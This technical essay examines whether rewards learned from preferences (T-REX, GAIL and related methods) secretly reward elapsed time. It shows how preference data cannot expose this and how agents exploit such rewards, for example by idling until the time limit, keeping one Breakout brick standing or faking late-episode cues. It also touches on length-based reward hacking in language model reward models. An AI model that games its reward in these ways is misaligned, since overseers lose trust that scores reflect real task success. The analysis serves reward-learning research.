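The idle player's return averaged about 0.001 per step and the strong player's about 0.019, so the learned reward was far lower for idle frames. The idle player had the higher return only because its game lasted so long. In Breakout, the average was 0.006 per step for a player that never released the ball and 0.014 for the strongest of the four partly trained players. If the network had tracked true elapsed time, the idle players' much longer games should have had the higher averages. Any estimate of elapsed time based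 on Breakout's bricks would have stayed at the start of the game, because the idle player's wall was intact. Part of the positive reward per step may also come from the method, which discards any reward function that gives the worst demonstration a negative return.

This evidence doesn't show that any learned reward tracked only elapsed time, but it doesn't rule out that the rewards used time, because time is correlated with progress and skill in these games. The four partly trained Breakout players had average scores of 1.9, 15.8, 27.7 and 41.2, and their games lasted about 203, 608, 849 and 1,021 steps. A frame from step 900 is late in the game, shows a damaged wall, and probably comes from one of the better players. A learned reward could score the frame highly for any of these reasons.

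### Time within an episode and time within training

T-REX also has an option called time-based rankings, which ranks demonstrations by how far into training the agent was when it produced them, instead of by score. This assumes that an agent gets better with practice. Time here means the age of the agent, not the timestep within an episode. Brown and colleagues tested the option on their simulated robots, where they did not use the start-time rule, so the label did not systematically favor later moments.

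Time-based rankings mostly gave results comparable to those with true rankings. With the weakest set of demonstrations, a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah travelled 51.39 units with time-based rankings and 46.90 with true ones. A hopping robot did worse with time-based rankings, at 10.66 against 15.13, but both figures were well above its best demonstration of 3.70. These results are evidence that practice usually improves an agent, but they have no bearing on whether a reward network has learned to estimate the timestep.

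### The rule in later work

The D-REX experiments kept the start-time rule for Atari under the name "progress constraint". Brown and colleagues formed 40,000 pairs of segments, each 50 to 200 frames long, in which the segment with less added randomness could not start earlier than the other. They used the same procedure for Enduro, where T-REX had used nearly whole episodes. The highest-scored Enduro observation shows the player's car passing another car in the T-REX experiment, but entering a new section of the track, where the lighting changes, in the D-REX experiment. Lighting that changes over a race is a time cue, so one would expect this shift if the rule had pushed the reward towards time. However, the demonstrations also differed, and a single observation from each experiment can't establish the cause.

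The rule also spread to general-purpose software. DI-engine's *TREX*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning library, justifies it by saying that later states in a trajectory are usually better than early ones. This claim is about tasks in general, whereas Brown and colleagues had presented the rule as helpful in particular Atari games. The documentation illustrates the method with Lunar Lander, where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The best demonstration scored about −50, and the trained agent reached 200. But when a landing ends in a crash, the last moments are the worst. The craft's height could also serve as a time cue, since it generally falls over the episode whether the landing goes well or badly.

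In a published copy of the code, *trex reward model*, the library applies the rule by picking the worse segment's start from the range that both episodes share, then picking the better segment's start anywhere from that point to the end of its own episode. The gap between the starts tends to be wider when the better episode is longer. With 1,000 possible starts in both episodes, the better segment starts 250 steps later on average. If the worse episode has only 400 possible starts and the better one still has 1,000, the average gap grows to 400 steps. The code applies the rule to every pair of short segments and has no setting to turn it off.

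After training, the same code logs the network's accuracy on the training pairs themselves. Under the default settings, all of these pairs follow the rule, so a network that had learned only to estimate the timestep could achieve excellent accuracy.

Some later accounts of T-REX leave the rule out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, a blog post that explains T-REX and D-REX, recommends cutting segments of the same length from both trajectories but does not mention where they should start. A programmer who followed it would probably draw the starts independently, which would remove the link between time and preference, at least for episodes of equal length. *TROFI* (2025) uses T-REX to add rewards to a fixed set of recorded behaviour, from which an agent learns without further practice. Its summary of T-REX specifies partial trajectories, as in the original, but not where they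 should start.

None of these later accounts describes an experiment that trains one reward with the rule and another without it on the same demonstrations, then compares how strongly each depends on time. Brown and colleagues compared the two ways of sampling in 2019, but reported only that the rule improved performance and gave no figures.

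## Why preference data cannot settle whether time matters

Collecting more comparisons often doesn't help determine whether a learned reward relies on time. If two segments start at the same timestep, a reward for elapsed time adds the same amount to both, so the comparison contains no information about it. If they start at different timesteps, the reward for time does affect the prediction, but the later segment is usually also the better one, so either time or achievement could explain the label.

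### What cancels in a time-matched pair

Suppose a network has learned the true reward exactly, except that it adds a bonus for the timestep:

$$\hat r(s,t) = r(s) + f(t).$$

Here $r(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$, and $f$ can be any function of the timestep $t$. In a time-matched pair, two segments of equal length $L$ start at the same step $a$ of their episodes. Both returns then include the same total bonus, $f(a) + \dots + f(a+L-1)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

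$$\hat R_A - \hat R_B = R_A - R_B.$$

The bonus therefore has no effect on the prediction, the training loss or the preference accuracy. For example, suppose two 50-step segments both start at step 400 and have true returns of 3 and 2. A bonus of $0.001t$ raises the returns to 24.2 and 23.2, and a bonus of $t$ raises them to 21,228 and 21,227. The predicted probability that the first segment is preferred is 0.73 with either bonus or with none. Such pairs give no information about $f$, however many are collected, and the same is true of pairs of whole episodes of equal length.

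The cancellation is exact only if the bonus depends on the timestep itself. A network that estimates time from the picture can give two different estimates at the same timestep. In Breakout, one clip might show 5 missing bricks and a time-matched clip 20, so a network that uses missing bricks as a clock scores the second clip higher. But the second clip is also better, so the label matches the network's ranking. A bonus based on an on-screen countdown would cancel completely, because the countdown runs at the same rate whatever the player does.

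Some bonuses also cancel when the segments start at different times. For a bonus $f$ to cancel in every pair of segments of length $L$, its total over $L$ consecutive steps must be the same wherever those steps begin. Moving the start from step $a$ to step $a+1$ removes $f(a)$ from the total and adds $f(a+L)$, so the two must be equal and the bonus must repeat every $L$ steps. A constant bonus does this, and so does a bonus of 1 on every fiftieth step if all segments last 50 steps. A bonus that keeps rising does not, so comparisons across different times can in principle detect it.

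### When the ambiguity is harmless

The same problem arises with features other than time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the fact that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even if the data are infinite, so the data identify the reward only partially. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policies. But if the data can't distinguish two rewards, nothing computed from the data can distinguish them either, so a better network or loss function would not recover $f$ from time-matched pairs.

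How episodes end determines whether a time bonus is harmless by this standard. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, the total bonus is always the same, so the best policy stays the best. Skalse and colleagues use an older result that covers this case. Potential shaping assigns each state a number, called its potential, which is 0 for states that end the episode. It then adds the change in potential to the reward for each step, discounting the new potential if the task has discounting. This never changes which policies are optimal.

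A time bonus in a fixed-length episode is a form of potential shaping if the state includes the timestep. Ignoring discounting, bonuses of 1, 2 and 3 in a three-step episode correspond to potentials of −6, −5 and −3 before the three steps and 0 at the end. If the agent can also end the episode after two steps, the two are no longer equivalent. Potential shaping would still add 6 in total, because the potential would go from −6 to 0, but the time bonus adds only 1 + 2 = 3. The bonus now favours longer episodes, which can change which policy is optimal.

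### Constant bonuses and early endings

The simplest example is a constant bonus added at every step, which cancels when two segments of equal length are compared. In the task from Knox and colleagues, the agent loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward turns that loss into a gain of 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, even though both rewards predict the same preferences between equal-length segments.

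Segments in which the episode ends early can supply the missing information. Knox and colleagues used three-step segments, and in some the episode ended after one or two steps. They filled the remaining steps with an absorbing state, in which nothing more happens and the reward is 0. A constant bonus of $c$ per step then adds $3c$ to a full segment but only $c$ to one that ends after its first step, so it affects the predicted preference between them.

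The same approach works for a bonus that changes with time. If two time-matched segments start at step 200, and one lasts 50 steps while the other ends after 20, only the longer one includes $f(220) + \dots + f(249)$. Comparing them gives some information about the bonus at those steps.

In an experiment with human raters, leaving out such pairs made the learned policy much worse. Knox and colleagues first collected 1,437 preferences between segments that always had the same number of steps before any ending. They fitted a reward on the usual assumption that people compare summed rewards, and the resulting policy scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. When they added pairs whose segments ended at different times, as well as pairs of a finished and an unfinished segment, the same method came close to optimal on the larger training sets.

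Knox and colleagues call this an imperfect fix because it assumes that people value the time after an episode ends at zero. A rater who thinks the robot could do something else useful once it finishes would not fit that assumption. Other common remedies, such as rescaling the learned reward or forcing all episodes to the same length, also set the constant using an assumption that the rater never confirmed.

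### Later and better in the same pairs

Comparisons across different times avoid the cancellation, but they have a different weakness. The argument that accuracy on such pairs can't reveal a dependence on time runs as follows:

1. Engineers draw the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs.
2. In these pairs, the later segment is usually the better one.
3. A reward that tracks time and the true reward therefore favour the same segment in most pairs.
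4. Preference accuracy therefore barely separates them.

This is confounding, where two possible explanations vary together and the data fit both. Suppose the two rewards disagree on 2% of pairs and the rater mislabels 10% of pairs at random. The true reward then matches 90% of the labels. The reward for time matches 90% of the labels where the two rewards agree and 10% where they disagree, or 88.4% overall. An engineer who sees 88.4% can't tell whether the network relies on time, because nobody knows that the true reward would have scored 90%. The 1.6-point difference could equally come from a slightly more careless rater.

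The start-time rule used for T-REX makes this worse, because it excludes every pair in which the better segment starts earlier. Suppose a reward consists of a steep time bonus plus a tiny fraction of the true reward. When two segments start at different times, the bonus gives the later one a higher score, and the rule guarantees that the later one is labelled better. When they start at the same time, the bonus cancels and the ranking depends only on the true reward. This reward could have an accuracy of 100%, as long as the labels on the time-matched pairs agree with the true reward, even though it would consist almost entirely of the time bonus.

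The argument depends on its claims about the data. If robots often lose progress, or if engineers draw the segment starts independently from equally long episodes, later segments may not be better often enough for time to score well. The test pairs may also come from new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels while the agent trained, so a rater could mark down an agent that had begun to exploit the learned reward. These labels help only if some of the new pairs compare the exploit with earlier, better behaviour. A pair of clips that both show the exploit at the same timestep would not expose the bonus.

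### Whether more data would be enough

One objection to the confounding argument is that the two rewards disagree on some pairs, and enough of those pairs should settle whether time matters. This is correct in an ideal case, where the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent the true reward, and the data cover every kind of comparison. The true reward then has the lowest expected loss, and adding a bonus that rises steadily with elapsed time would increase that loss.

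However, the correlation between time and progress means that measuring the effect of time takes more data. In ordinary linear regression with two explanatory variables, a correlation of $\rho$ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. In the garment-folding recordings, elapsed time and estimated progress had a correlation of 0.98, which gives a factor of about 25. An engineer would therefore need about 25 times as many pairs to measure the effect of time as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. The formula is only approximate for preference data, but it shows that the objection has some force, since the number of pairs needed is large but finite.

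When a misleading cue correlates perfectly with what people care about, no number of comparisons can separate the two. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward for redness can fit all the labels. They simulated this problem, with colour and size going together in training, and tested the learned rewards after swapping the colours. Their method also gives the network a short reason for each preference, such as that the arm picked up the large box. Across their experiments, its accuracy under such shifts was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines. The result supports the view that a different kind of information is needed, although the misleading cue here was colour, not time.

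A neural network can also fit the exceptions and still use elapsed time as a cue. If a few training pairs show a robot dropping a plate, the network can learn to give low scores to plates on the floor and keep its time bonus everywhere else. It would then rank those pairs correctly too. The bonus would cause errors only when an agent did something absent from the training data, such as waiting next to a half-full rack.

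Labelling errors make the exceptions harder to use, because a mislabelled ordinary pair also seems to show that the earlier segment was better. Tien and colleagues simulated a rater who chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. Test accuracy stayed high, but the trained agents did much worse. With this noise, adding more preferences seemed to hurt performance. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than rewards trained on less data with an accuracy of 0.985.

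Their experiments with clean labels test more directly whether quantity helps. Each cell below gives the accuracy on held-out pairs, then the trained agent's success rate.

| Task (Tien and colleagues) | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 0.939, 4.0% | 0.962, 5.3% | 0.966, 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 0.891, 5.7% | 0.960, 43.7% | 0.976, 60.3% | 99.0% |
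| Scratch an itch | 0.869, 0.0% | 0.918, 0.3% | 0.928, 1.3% | 97.0% |

More preference data helped considerably in the feeding task but hardly at all in the scratching task. In the reaching task, the success rate rose slightly, but the agent's true return fell from −13.3 with the smallest dataset to −42.7 with the largest, compared with −5.6 for a competent policy.

With the largest dataset, the learned reward gave a higher return to the agent's poor policy than to the competent one in all three tasks (277 versus 124 in feeding, for example), so the agents did not fail for lack of reinforcement learning. A larger network did not solve the problem either. In one comparison, it came closer than a small network to the true reward on the states in the preference data, but was further from it on the states that the agent visited.

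### How far this evidence applies to time

In the reaching task, the true reward depended on the distance between the fingertip and the target and on the size of the action. The network also received the joint angles, the joints' angular velocities and the target's coordinates, which were misleading cues unrelated to elapsed time. When Tien and colleagues removed these inputs, performance improved drastically.

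These experiments could not have tested for a time bonus. Tien and colleagues compared whole trajectories, which they define as running from the first step to a fixed horizon, so any reward term that depended only on the timestep would have cancelled in every pair. The results are evidence that a confounded cue can survive tens of thousands of comparisons, but not that elapsed time would.

In the reaching data, high joint velocity correlated only slightly with high reward, yet the network still rewarded it. Elapsed time usually correlates much more strongly with achievement, so one might expect a network to rely on it more. But an agent has less control over time than over velocity. The arm could spin far faster than in most of the training data and collect a correspondingly large reward, whereas no agent can advance the timestep by more than one per step. It can only prolong the episode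 or change whatever the network uses as a time cue.

The feeding task is a closer parallel to Breakout, because its misleading feature was part of the true reward. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a shorter distance. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing the irrelevant inputs did not help, because the network needed the spoon's position. Similarly, hiding the bricks in Breakout to remove a time cue would also hide what the player has achieved.

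Tien and colleagues suspect that, in the scratching task, the network learned simple correlations that held throughout a trajectory and so missed a true cause that involved many variables. Performance rose sharply when they added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. If they are right, a network should tend to rely on elapsed time, since few cues are simpler or more consistent.

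Their results for HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, however, show that more data can correct a learned reward when the true cause is simple and visible. The true reward here depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input. With 780 pairs, the learned reward ranked the poor policy it had produced above the expert. With 52,326 pairs, it correctly ranked the expert higher, with a return of 816 against 191 for the trained agent. The agent trained on the corrected reward still succeeded in only 33% of runs, compared with 86% for the expert, which Tien and colleagues attribute mainly to the reinforcement learning.

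Later work on language models has adopted the same diagnosis. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted, to reward models that are accurate on familiar data but don't capture the causes of the preferences. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that determine the true reward from those that only accompany it, such as the length of an answer. It requires the score to stay the same when only the accompanying features change. For elapsed time, this would mean that a scene gets the same score at step 100 as at step 900. Ordinary preference accuracy doesn't measure this, because the test pairs rarely show the same scene at two times.

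### If people don't add up rewards

Another objection is that people may not judge clips by summed reward. Knox and colleagues tested this on 1,812 choices that 50 people made between short clips of a delivery van. Their regret model had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing.

The confounding would be much weaker if raters judged clips purely by regret. A clip of a robot efficiently loading its first plate and a clip of it efficiently loading its last both have zero regret, because neither wastes any effort, so a rater would be indifferent between them. Elapsed time would then predict raters' choices well only if the robots also behaved more competently later on.

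The cancellation, by contrast, would become more general. In fixed-length episodes, adding $f(t)$ to the reward leaves the regret of every clip unchanged, wherever the clip starts. The bonus raises the best return available from the clip's first state, but it raises the clip's own reward plus the best return available afterward by the same amount. Regret-based preferences therefore carry no information about $f$, even when they compare clips from different times. This does no harm, since the bonus doesn't change the best policy in that setting. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many regret-based preferences, covering all possible pairs, are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Preferences based on summed reward don't guarantee this.

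Real raters seem to fall in between. Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model, in which a clip's score is a weighted sum of the value of its first state, the reward collected within it and the value of its last state. The weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32. Under pure regret, all three weights would be the same size, so these raters adjusted for a good starting position only about half as much as regret requires.

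That leaves some advantage for later clips. Suppose two vans drive perfectly on roads where they lose 1 point per step, but one clip starts five steps closer to the destination. Its first and last states are each worth 5 points more, which raises its score by 5 × (0.32 − 0.18) = 0.7. The model then predicts that a rater would choose the later clip about two times in three, although the driving is equally good. This is a rough estimate from average weights in a single simple game, but it suggests that people's judgements still favour later clips, though less strongly than if they judged only by where each clip ends.

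Engineers usually fit the summed-reward model whether or not people judge that way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that if raters use regret instead, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. The exact advantage would preserve the optimal policies if used as a reward. But the learned version has errors, and preferences between equal-length clips don't determine its overall level, just as they don't for a reward.

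The level of the learned reward can determine whether the agent ever finishes an episode. In 1,080 runs on small grid-worlds, Knox and colleagues compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action it scored highest. The two performed differently in 75 runs. The researchers could predict which would do better in 73 of these by checking whether the agent could earn a positive total by travelling in a loop. If it could, the best policy under that reward was to keep circling and never end the episode. Adding segments with early endings moved the learned scores of the best actions closer to 0, but not all the way.

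## What an agent learns from a reward that rises with time

An agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, so a bonus for elapsed time changes its behaviour only if some actions collect more of the bonus than others. In fixed-length episodes with an exact clock, the bonus is the same whatever the agent does. The agent can collect more by prolonging episodes that could end early, or by changing the picture if the network estimates the time from it.

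### Fixed-length episodes and an exact clock

Suppose every episode lasts $T$ steps and the learned reward includes a bonus $f(t)$ that depends only on the timestep. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, every policy collects the same total bonus:

$$f(0) + \gamma f(1) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} f(T-1).$$

For example, a bonus of $0.01t$ adds up to 199 over 200 undiscounted steps, whether the robot loads all its plates or none. An agent trained on this bonus alone learns nothing, because every policy earns the same total. Adding the bonus to the true reward does no harm.

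Like the undiscounted bonuses of 1, 2 and 3 considered earlier, a discounted time bonus is a form of potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that such shaping is safe. If each state $s$ has a potential $\Phi(s)$, the shaping adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it again on departure, so only the potentials of the first and last states affect the total. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change can lead to worse policies in some tasks.

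For a time bonus, the potential at each timestep is minus the discounted bonuses still to come:

$$\Phi(t) = -\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t} f(k), \qquad \Phi(T) = 0.$$

The sum in $\gamma\Phi(t+1)$ contains every term of the sum in $\Phi(t)$ except the first, $f(t)$, so $\gamma\Phi(t+1) - \Phi(t) = f(t)$. With bonuses of 1, 2 and 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, the potentials are −5.23, −4.7, −3 and 0. The bonus for the first step is then 0.9 × (−4.7) + 5.23 = 1, as it should be.

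The original proof assumed that a state's potential never changes. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that if the potential depends only on time, the argument works as long as the state includes the timestep.

These results are about which policy is best, not how easily an agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a constant to the potential made shaping more effective in deep reinforcement learning, even though the constant should make no difference in theory.

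A time bonus could also mislead an agent that can't see the timestep. Many agents estimate the value of each state and judge an action partly by the value of the state it leads to. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that these estimates can go wrong when episodes have a time limit and the agent doesn't know how much time is left, because the same scene has different values at different times. With a bonus of $0.001t$, 1,000-step episodes and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of the remaining bonuses is about 20 at step 100 and about 75 at step 700. If the rack usually holds one plate at step 100 and three at step 700, the agent may attribute the difference in value to the plates.

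In this example, the mistake would encourage useful work. But the agent could just as easily attribute the difference to a cluttered worktop, or anything else common late in an episode. Pardo and colleagues gave their agents the remaining time as an extra input, which significantly improved performance on simulated robot tasks. The same input would let an agent separate the time bonus from the effects of its own actions.

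### Episodes that can end early

The equivalence with potential-based shaping fails if an episode ends after $n$ steps, with $n$ smaller than $T$. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives what shaping adds to the return of an episode that stops at a given point. For the time bonus, this is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t f(t) = \gamma^n\Phi(n) - \Phi(0).$$

$\Phi(0)$ is the same for every policy, but the other term depends on what the agent did, because it equals minus the discounted bonuses the agent missed by stopping early. Grześ shows that shaping is safe in such tasks if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. In his counterexample, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With any discount factor above about 0.1, the agent prefers the ending with no reward.

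A time bonus can make a plate-loading robot earn more by idling than by finishing promptly. Suppose the robot receives 100 for loading the last plate, which ends the episode, plus a bonus of $0.01t$ at each step $t$. It earns 101.9 if it finishes after 20 steps, 299 if it finishes after 200, and 199 if it idles for 200 steps and never finishes. With a slope below about 0.005, finishing after 20 steps would earn more than idling for 200. But without discounting, and if waiting carries no risk, any positive slope makes it best to finish at the last possible step.

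Discounting, the time limit and the overall level of the reward all affect this result.

| Conditions | Return for finishing after 20 steps | Return for finishing at the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, limit of 200 steps | 101.9 | 299.0 |
| Discount factor of 0.99, limit of 200 steps | 84.3 | 72.5 |
| Discount factor of 0.99, limit of 1,000 steps | 84.3 | 99.0 |
| No discounting, limit of 200 steps, bonus shifted to average zero | 82.0 | 100.0 |

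With discounting, the robot should finish promptly if the limit is 200 steps but wait if the limit is 1,000. In the last row, the bonus is negative for the first half of the episode, so a short delay lowers the total reward. Finishing after 21 steps earns 81.2, and the robot has to wait more than 180 steps to earn more than 82. An agent that improves through small changes might therefore learn to finish quickly, even though waiting until the limit is optimal. The same preferences can produce a prompt or a slow robot, depending on settings the raters never see.

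Other rewards that accumulate at every step can have this effect too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. Pardo and colleagues saw something similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose reward includes a bonus for staying upright. Without discounting or information about the remaining time, the agent learned to stay in place and collect at least that bonus. An agent that knew the remaining time instead hopped forward and threw itself ahead at the end to gain distance, so the bonus alone did not cause the idling.

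If engineers knew the time bonus exactly, they could remove the incentive to wait. They could give the agent all the bonuses it would miss by finishing early. The robot that finishes after 20 steps would then receive another 197.1, bringing its total to 299. Alternatively, they could subtract the accumulated bonus at the end, an approach that *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) develops for bonuses that encourage exploration. This would deduct 1.9 from the robot that finishes after 20 steps and 199 from the one that finishes after 200, leaving both with 100. However, a reward network trained on preferences outputs a single number, and nobody knows how much of it is a bonus for time.

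### Time cues that the agent can change

When a network estimates time from the picture, the total bonus can vary even if every episode has the same length. Suppose a visual cue normally rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, and the network uses its level as the reward. An agent that leaves the cue alone earns about 50, while one that pushes it to 1 within the first 10 steps and keeps it there earns about 95. The agent therefore has a reason to make the scene look like the end of an episode as soon as it can.

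In Breakout, where the cue is the number of missing bricks, rewarding the cue encourages good play at first. But a full wall returns once the player clears the last brick. An agent rewarded at every step for the share of bricks missing would therefore get more reward by leaving one brick standing and keeping the ball in play, and it would then stop scoring points.

Other cues stop tracking achievement sooner. Suppose empty packets pile up on the worktop as a robot cooks a meal, and the reward network has learned to associate more packets with later, better moments. The robot could earn a high reward by opening every packet without cooking anything. It might even make a bigger pile than any in the training data, and the network's output is unreliable for such piles. Similarly, the arm in Tien and colleagues' reaching task spun faster than in most of its training data. The damage therefore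 depends on how easily the agent can change the cue without doing the task.

Language models have a related problem with answer length. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so a reward model can learn to favour length itself, and a language model trained on it can then add words without adding substance. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026, when *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* treated length as a feature to separate from the causes of the true reward. Answer length differs from elapsed time in two ways. A language reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer, so extra words help only if they raise that score, whereas in an episode that can end early, every extra step with a positive reward adds to the total. A language model can also choose the length of its answer, while an agent in a fixed-length episode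 can't change how much time passes.

### When a good result says little about the reward

Training an agent on a learned reward can fail to reveal these faults because of the way episodes end. The sign of the reward is enough to solve CartPole (positive) or MountainCar (negative). An elapsed-time reward that never goes negative could therefore produce an excellent CartPole agent without containing any information about the pole. That information comes from the rule for ending episodes, which an engineer wrote with the task in mind.

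An experiment in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this leak in GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), a method for learning from demonstrations. GAIL trains a network called a discriminator to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, then rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The experiment used a fixed, untrained discriminator that always gave a probability of 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. On Hopper, where an episode ends if the robot falls, the agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The documentation of the imitation library cites the paper when it reports that GAIL reached a third of expert performance without seeing any expert demonstrations,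 which is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

This result therefore shows how well an agent can do on one task with a constant reward, not how well GAIL learns without demonstrations. The usual GAIL reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the behaviour came from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that this reward is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus even when the discriminator is poor. An alternative, $\log D$, is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end the episode.

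A small example shows how a survival bonus can make a detour more rewarding than the demonstrated path. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before it reaches the goal. For a discriminator trained to convergence on these two paths, $D$ is 1/2 for the move from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With a reward of $-\ln(1-D)$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 1.78, while the detour has a return of 2.44 because the agent is rewarded twice for the move from state 1 to state 2.

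Kostrikov and colleagues also found this problem on two tasks in which a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly. With the positive reward and no correction for how episodes end, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. They fixed this by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends instead of assuming that reward is zero. The agent could then learn that finishing was desirable, and it quickly came to imitate the demonstrations.

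A blog post by Amanda Dsouza (2022), *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, demonstrates the opposite bias. She trained a discriminator without the expert's demonstrations, so its reward was negative and gave no information about what was on the screen. In mazes where reaching the goal ended the episode, the agent learned quickly, while a version of GAIL with access to the demonstrations failed. But the method stopped working in a grid where the agent could also end the episode by entering lava. A negative reward at every step makes both endings attractive, so its sign doesn't help the agent choose between them. Dsouza also tried several constant rewards in her mazes and could not get them to work, so a suitable sign alone does not guarantee learning.

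The imitation documentation recommends fixed-length episodes for evaluating reward learning. It adds that the correction by Kostrikov and colleagues lets different algorithms exploit the leak equally but does not remove it. When episode lengths vary, an algorithm biased towards positive rewards can look better on CartPole and worse on MountainCar for reasons unrelated to how well it learns.

Fixed-length episodes expose a reward that contains only elapsed time, since the agent learns nothing from it. But they can fail to reveal a time bonus added to an otherwise correct reward, because the bonus is harmless when the length is fixed. The same reward could make an agent delay when success ends the episode. A thorough evaluation would therefore include both kinds of episode and measure how long the agent takes to finish, as well as how often it succeeds.

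### Success with wrong rewards on recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without further practice. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that such agents can perform well even with wrong rewards. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on robot movement and object-handling tasks. On some Hopper datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards did much better than the recorded behaviour, and a few beat agents trained on the true reward.

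Li and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to survive without any help from the reward, for two reasons that work together. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they avoid actions that could lead to situations missing from the data. The recordings also tend to stop when something goes badly wrong. In Hopper, an agent that stays within recorded situations therefore has to avoid falling, and in one dataset the score was almost proportional to episode length.

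The running robot HalfCheetah is a useful comparison because all its recordings last 1,000 steps. With wrong rewards, most agents did no better than the recorded behaviour, though that could still mean expert performance if the recordings came from an expert. The reward also mattered more when the dataset contained many kinds of behaviour, because the agent had many ways to stay within the data.

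A bias related to length can help even when speed matters. In 15 object-handling tasks, failed recordings stopped after 500 steps, while successful ones ended in a goal state that the algorithms treated as lasting forever. The two algorithms with the strongest pessimism generally matched or beat direct copying of the recorded actions, even with wrong rewards, including random and negated ones that gave long failures higher returns within the recordings.

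The findings of Li and colleagues affect how one should judge a reward that rises with time, though the researchers did not test one. TROFI, for instance, adds T-REX rewards to recorded behaviour, so an agent trained this way could do well because of the recordings rather than the rewards. Li and colleagues suggest also training the same algorithm on wrong rewards. If an agent trained with every reward set to zero does just as well, the first agent's success is no evidence that the learned reward captured the task.

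### Retraining an agent on a frozen reward

When the agent and the reward network learn together, the agent's success may depend on how the reward changed during training. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the final reward could also train a new agent. They froze the reward network, trained a randomly initialised agent on it, and used the true reward to measure that agent's performance.

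On HalfCheetah, the researchers varied how much practice the original agent had during reward learning but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of practice, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward. More practice made the original agents better but the new agents worse. They suspect that a skilled original agent produces mostly good behaviour for comparison, so the network learns little about the poor behaviour a new agent starts with.

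A simpler test used two rooms, with reward only for staying in the inner one. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. They found that single networks sometimes gave very high rewards to places the original agent had rarely visited, and averaging reduced these errors.

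These experiments did not test for dependence on time, and retraining would not always reveal it. In fixed-length episodes, an exact time bonus is as harmless to the new agent as it was to the original. In CartPole, a new agent would again learn to keep the pole up. Retraining is more likely to help when the reward contains a cue the agent can change, because the new agent may find an exploit that the original missed. Someone still has to judge the result by the true task, since an agent that exploits the learned reward will also score highly on it.

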